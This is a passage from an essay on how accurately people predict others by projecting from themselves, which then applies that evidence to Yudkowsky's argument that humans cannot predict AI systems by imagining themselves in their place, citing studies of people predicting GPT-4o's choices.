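Someone who knew which response was more common, and always predicted that one, would be right with a probability of p.

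| Share giving the more common response (%) | Right by self-projection (%) | Right by predicting the more common response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 52 | 60 |
| 80 | 68 | 80 |
| 90 | 82 | 90 |
| 99 | 98 | 99 |

A typical person who predicted a random member of the public from her own answers would have been right at most 68% of the time on the statements that Krueger and Clement kept. On those they excluded because nearly everyone gave the same answer, she would have been right at least 68% of the time, and often far more. Better information about the group would also have helped her less with the excluded statements. When 80% of people give the same answer, knowing the majority's response raises her accuracy by 12 percentage points, but at 99% it raises it by only one. Krueger and Clement note that the further the true shares are from 50%, the more likely a person's answers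 are to represent the group.

Many responses in daily life are common to nearly everyone. Almost everybody pulls their hand away from a hot stove, resents an insult, and wants to be warned before someone turns out the light. Psychologists have little reason to ask about such responses. Eyal and colleagues instead used jokes at the expense of men or women, posters for films aimed at one sex, and statements about matters such as wanting to spend a year in London or Paris.

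Two experiments that Eyal and colleagues describe come closer to testing shared responses. In one, by Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), participants guessed how another person felt about emotionally powerful pictures. Some watched a video of the person's face, while others saw the pictures. Those who saw the pictures could go by their own reactions, and they were much more accurate. Participants also greatly overestimated how well they could read faces. In the other, by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2009), participants predicted how they would feel about an event they knew nothing about. They did better if they heard how another person had felt about it than if they learned details of the event. In both experiments, one person's reaction predicted another's better than the information participants thought more useful.

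### How far this limits the pessimistic reading

The choice of questions matters most for the evidence of error in consensus estimates and in predictions of opinions and tastes, because those errors come from differences between people. It matters much less for the curse of knowledge. Almost anyone who hears only the taps will fail to name the song, so the tappers were wrong about a response that nearly all listeners shared. Empathy gaps also affect shared responses. Nearly everyone gets thirsty after hard exercise and dreads dancing alone in front of an audience. People who are not in those situations can tell by self-projection that the feeling will be unpleasant, but they underestimate how strong it will be.

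High accuracy on shared responses is also weak evidence that people understand each other as individuals. A man can predict that his wife would hate to break her leg, but so can a stranger. Partners most need to understand each other on matters where they might differ, such as whether to have children or move abroad. On these questions, people's low accuracy in predicting opinions is more relevant than their high accuracy in predicting shared responses.

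None of these studies used a representative sample of the predictions people make in everyday life. A researcher could collect one by messaging people at random times of day, asking what they expect someone near them to do, want or feel, and then checking with that person. Suppose that 90 out of 100 such predictions concerned responses that 99% of people share, and the other ten concerned matters on which people split 60 to 40. Someone who always assumed that others would respond as she does would be right about 93 times. An experiment that tested her only on the ten divisive matters would find her right 52% of the time, a correct figure for those matters but well below her accuracy in daily life.

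The overall accuracy found in such a study would depend heavily on whether the researcher counted routine predictions, such as the hundreds a driver makes on the way to work, most of them about whether other cars will stop at red lights. A high figure would also not prove that self-projection made the predictions accurate, since drivers know the traffic rules and have watched other drivers for years. To test that, the researcher would have to compare people's predictions with their own responses, and look in particular at the cases where the two differed.

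The results might also help explain why people are so overconfident about their partners. If most everyday predictions come true, people have good reason to trust their judgment in general, and may carry that trust over to questions where it fails. Researchers could test this by adding to the couples' questionnaire some statements that nearly everyone would endorse. If people are as confident about these statements as about the original ones, they cannot tell which of their predictions rest on a response that nearly everyone shares.

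## Whether AI-risk arguments overrated prediction among humans

Some early writers on the dangers of AI argued that people can predict one another by consulting their own minds, but that the same habit will mislead them about a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of these writers, called the habit empathic inference. If people often mispredict even each other, the difference between the two cases may be smaller than it looks, or the warning about machines may be stronger.

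### The 2008 argument

Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He starts by claiming that all humans share one basic mental design. If a complicated adaptation needed ten genes, and half the population carried each of them independently of the others, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. The adaptation would hardly ever work, so natural selection could not favour it. Yudkowsky concludes that in a sexually reproducing species, complicated machinery either becomes universal or never evolves. Simpler variations can survive, which is why one robin has smoother feathers than another although both have wings. He also cites evidence that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust,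 anger, fear and surprise, and show these feelings with the same facial expressions.

The next step in the argument is that every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human with a mind much like their own, so they evolved to understand other people by imagining themselves in their place. Yudkowsky writes that consulting one's own brain "works fine, as an adaptive instinct, if you need to predict other humans".

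An AI, however, need not share the human design. Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all biological life. He says two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, and concludes that nobody can legitimately predict an AI by asking what a human would do in its place.

People imagine nonhuman minds as humanlike, often without noticing. In a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, participants who firmly believed that God could be in several places at once retold stories about God as if God were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Other participants read the same stories about Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered the whole earth, and also pictured it as humanlike, though less so. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would assume, just as unthinkingly, that a system they did not understand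 would be friendly.

### What "works fine" could mean

Yudkowsky does not say how accurate a method has to be to work fine, and he might mean only that it beats chance. Predicting other people from oneself is almost guaranteed to beat chance within one's own group, at least on yes-or-no questions, but it can do worse than chance when the target belongs to a different group, as it could have when Hoch's business students predicted the tastes of American consumers.

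A stronger reading is that the method is good enough for everyday dealings. This is plausible, because many everyday predictions concern reactions that nearly everyone shares, but no study has measured it. This reading also best fits the words "as an adaptive instinct", since natural selection can favour a habit that causes many mistakes if it helps more than the alternatives and most of its mistakes do little harm. Our ancestors needed to know that a neighbour would be furious if they took his food more than they needed to know his opinion on 20 unrelated subjects.

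The evidence on strangers' opinions, mug prices and tapped songs contradicts the strongest reading of the AI-risk arguments, which is that people can rely on themselves as a guide to others even where they differ.

None of this refutes the claim that humans share one mental design. People with the same basic mind can still react differently because they differ in what they know, what they grew up eating and how hungry they are. Yudkowsky's first premise therefore supports his second only for reactions that depend on what people share.

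Where people differ, a person's own response is an unreliable guide to how others will respond, but she can seldom find a better one without new information.

### What the argument needed

Yudkowsky knew that people misjudge each other. In *Self-Anchoring*, a 2007 blog post, he described the director task and concluded that people usually adjust too little from their own point of view. He attributed this to the brain's hardware. An AI might simulate a separate visual cortex to imagine what a human sees, but a person has only one and must use it for both points of view, so some of her own perspective gets into her picture of the other person. We can put our feet in other people's shoes, he wrote, "but we keep our own socks on". The sentence about querying one's own brain was in his August 2006 draft and appeared unchanged in the published book. The question is therefore how much the argument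 depended on that sentence.

The AI-risk argument against predicting AIs from ourselves holds whether people predict one another well or badly. A person's own response is evidence about someone else's only if the two people are alike in the relevant way. Nothing guarantees that an AI is like a human in that way, so people have no general justification for predicting an AI from themselves.

The claim about humans helps explain why people make the mistake. If putting themselves in another's place usually works, people will do it automatically when they meet something that talks or solves problems. The everyday reading of the claim is enough for this explanation. People may do this even if they are not right very often, as long as they seldom notice their errors. The couples who predicted each other's opinions, for instance, were far more confident than accurate.

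An argument that compared humans and machines as risks would need the strongest reading. For example, the evidence on self-projection would count against the argument that it is safer to give power to a person than to an AI because we can tell what the person will do with it. People are poor at predicting how others will act in a state or situation that they themselves have not experienced.

The human evidence does not bear on what may be the weaker part of the chapter, the step from the number of possible minds to the nature of actual AIs. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky warns that putting oneself in the place of a fully generic mind yields a "generally wrong, anthropomorphic answer", but engineers do not pick AIs at random from all possible minds. They train today's language models on vast amounts of human writing, which could make the models behave like people in some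 respects and not in others. Researchers have to measure how closely a given system resembles people.

### Whether resemblance is the only way to understand a mind

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He argued that people can't understand a brain the way physicists understand gravity, by observing it and building a theory from scratch, because a brain is so complex that nobody would find a good hypothesis within a lifetime. People understand other brains only because their own is very similar and they can make it behave in a similar way. He limited the claim to humans, since an AI could build a separate model of a person without becoming anything like one.

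The claim is wrong about how people make particular predictions. The couples who predicted each other best had asked each other. A man who has heard his wife say she would hate to live in Paris can predict her answer without imagining being her. Buyers' agents in the mug experiments learned from feedback what owners wanted. People also learn general facts that they could not discover by introspection, such as that about one person in ten is left-handed.

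In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict confidently that they will arrive at the airport. He cannot simulate the friend's route-finding, because he does not know the streets, and he does not need to. He only needs to know where the friend has agreed to go and that people usually do what they have agreed to do. This knowledge is much like the rules that theory-theorists think people use. In another essay on Read the Sequences, he suspects that a year in China or Dubai would teach a person more about what she takes for granted in her own culture than reading history would. This also gives experience a role that imagination cannot fill.

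A more modest version of the claim is compatible with these examples. Resemblance might supply the basic ideas, such as wanting and fearing, while questions and experience supply the details. The wife's answer about Paris is useful to her husband because he already knows what it is to hate living somewhere, and he may know this only because he has hated things himself. Experiments on adults can hardly test this claim, because every participant already has a human mind and years of practice with other people. The experiments do show that resemblance is not enough to predict individuals accurately, and that much of the improvement in accuracy comes from other sources.

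### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, in 2025. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page of its online supplement, the contrast between humans and AI has become a matter of degree. They write that imagining oneself in another's place works better when the other is similar to oneself. They add that many people have wrongly assumed that somebody else would act as they would, sometimes with fatal results, and that people must take great care to set aside their human assumptions when predicting an alien or an AI.

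"Works better" fits the evidence more closely than "works fine", and it is close to Heal and Goldman's condition that the two minds be relevantly similar.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against the opposite mistake, which they call mechanomorphism. This is the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, rigid and without imagination. They recommend predicting an AI by reasoning from how its developers made it and how it behaves, which means learning about the system rather than imagining being it. This advice is in tension with their remark elsewhere on the page that a humanlike mind has little choice but to act out the mind it wants to predict.

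### If people err with each other, they should err more with AI

The most direct reading of the human evidence strengthens the warning about AI. In the mug experiments, owners and buyers allowed for at most about two thirds of the difference between them. Suppose a person always allows for two thirds of the difference between herself and her target. She will be wrong by 1 point if they differ by 3 points on some scale, and by 10 if they differ by 30.

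Studies of different human groups support the same conclusion. Hoch's subjects far more often projected too much onto consumers than onto fellow students. In Krueger and Clement's experiment, the least typical students showed the largest truly false consensus effect.

People can also go wrong while correcting themselves. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2006 draft, an illustrator who has drawn an alien insect carrying off a woman is challenged about it. He replies that the insect would soon notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer it. He has considered the alien's point of view, but he never asks why a creature that likes hard shells would want to change. Someone who predicts another person by adjusting from her own view has at least a rough idea of what might differ, such as age, politics or upbringing. When she predicts an AI, she may not know which of her assumptions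 to drop.

This inference assumes that people keep projecting onto targets that are obviously unlike them. They might project less, as people sometimes do with groups they see as different. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that people expect different responses to the same query from an AI than from another person, so they make some allowance for the difference.

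*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) is the best test so far. It had 300 Americans make nine choices involving risk, delay, generosity and strategy, then predict the average choice that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made when told to decide for a human user. Predictions within 10% earned a bonus. Later, another 300 people made the same choices and predicted each other's. People projected nearly as strongly onto GPT-4o as onto other people: the link between their own choice and their prediction was on average 0.87 times as strong for GPT-4o. Their average predictions about people were nearly right, but in every problem their average prediction about GPT-4o was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Some of the accuracy about people arose because individual errors cancel out when predictors and targets belong to the same group. If everyone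 had predicted that others would choose as they did, the average prediction would have been exactly right. Errors don't cancel in this way when the target is outside the group. GPT-4o is a single model, now old, and it had to answer without reasoning first, so the size of the error may not hold for newer systems. The table gives averages for three of the problems.

| Decision | People's choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Second group's choice | Their prediction for each other |
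|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a game where betrayal pays more (%) | 57 | 51 | 10 | 55 | 56 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 20 | 24 |
| Tokens staked on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 | 31 | 33 |

### If people learn about each other, they can learn about AI

The opposite inference is that if people predict each other well partly because they ask, observe and remember, an AI's lack of resemblance to them matters less, since they can observe an AI too. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) found that people can predict an algorithm very accurately once they have the right idea of what it does. Participants whose idea fully matched the algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour correctly 97.5% of the time on average, and those whose idea was a close match did so 90% of the time.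 Forming the right idea was harder than using it, and in all but one of the conditions most participants formed a different one, although many of them still predicted the algorithm well.

Some of what people have learned is a poor guide to AI, however, because they learned it from humans. Somebody who can solve a hard problem in economics can almost always do simple arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of a language model that calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. People who saw one answer predicted well how a human would do on another question, but predicted badly for a language model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes AI abilities as having a different "shape" from human ones, which makes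 them hard for people to simulate. GPT-4, for instance, became much worse at a counting task when the right answer was a number that seldom appears in text. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but the assumption that anyone who can do the hard task can do the easy one still comes from experience with people.

Experience with AI might replace those rules, but casual use does not seem to be enough. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who used AI often or paid for it predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than other participants. These users had probably never checked such guesses against its actual choices, so the result reveals little about what proper feedback could achieve.

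Asking, which worked best for couples, is also less useful with language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about themselves with their behaviour. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, scoring 0.35 against 0.24. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying their own tendencies. A person who questions a model therefore learns something about AI assistants in general but very little about that model in particular. Where models behave alike, what she learns from one is still useful for predicting others.

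The two inferences are compatible because they concern different situations. Where people can watch an AI repeatedly and check their predictions, they can learn to predict it without resembling it. In a new situation they have no record to go on. They can still predict another person from their own reaction, which will often be right because nearly everyone shares so many reactions, but they don't have that reason to rely on their own reaction when predicting an AI. What they learned earlier may not carry over either, as happened with the buyers' agents when the object changed.

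Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Garry Kasparov's matches against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which show both the value of learning and its limits. In 1989, Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996, he lost his first game to an early version of Deep Blue but won the match. He said he had worked out the computer's priorities and avoided giving it any concrete goal to calculate towards. He thought he could stay ahead for a few more years, but he lost to Deep Blue the next year.
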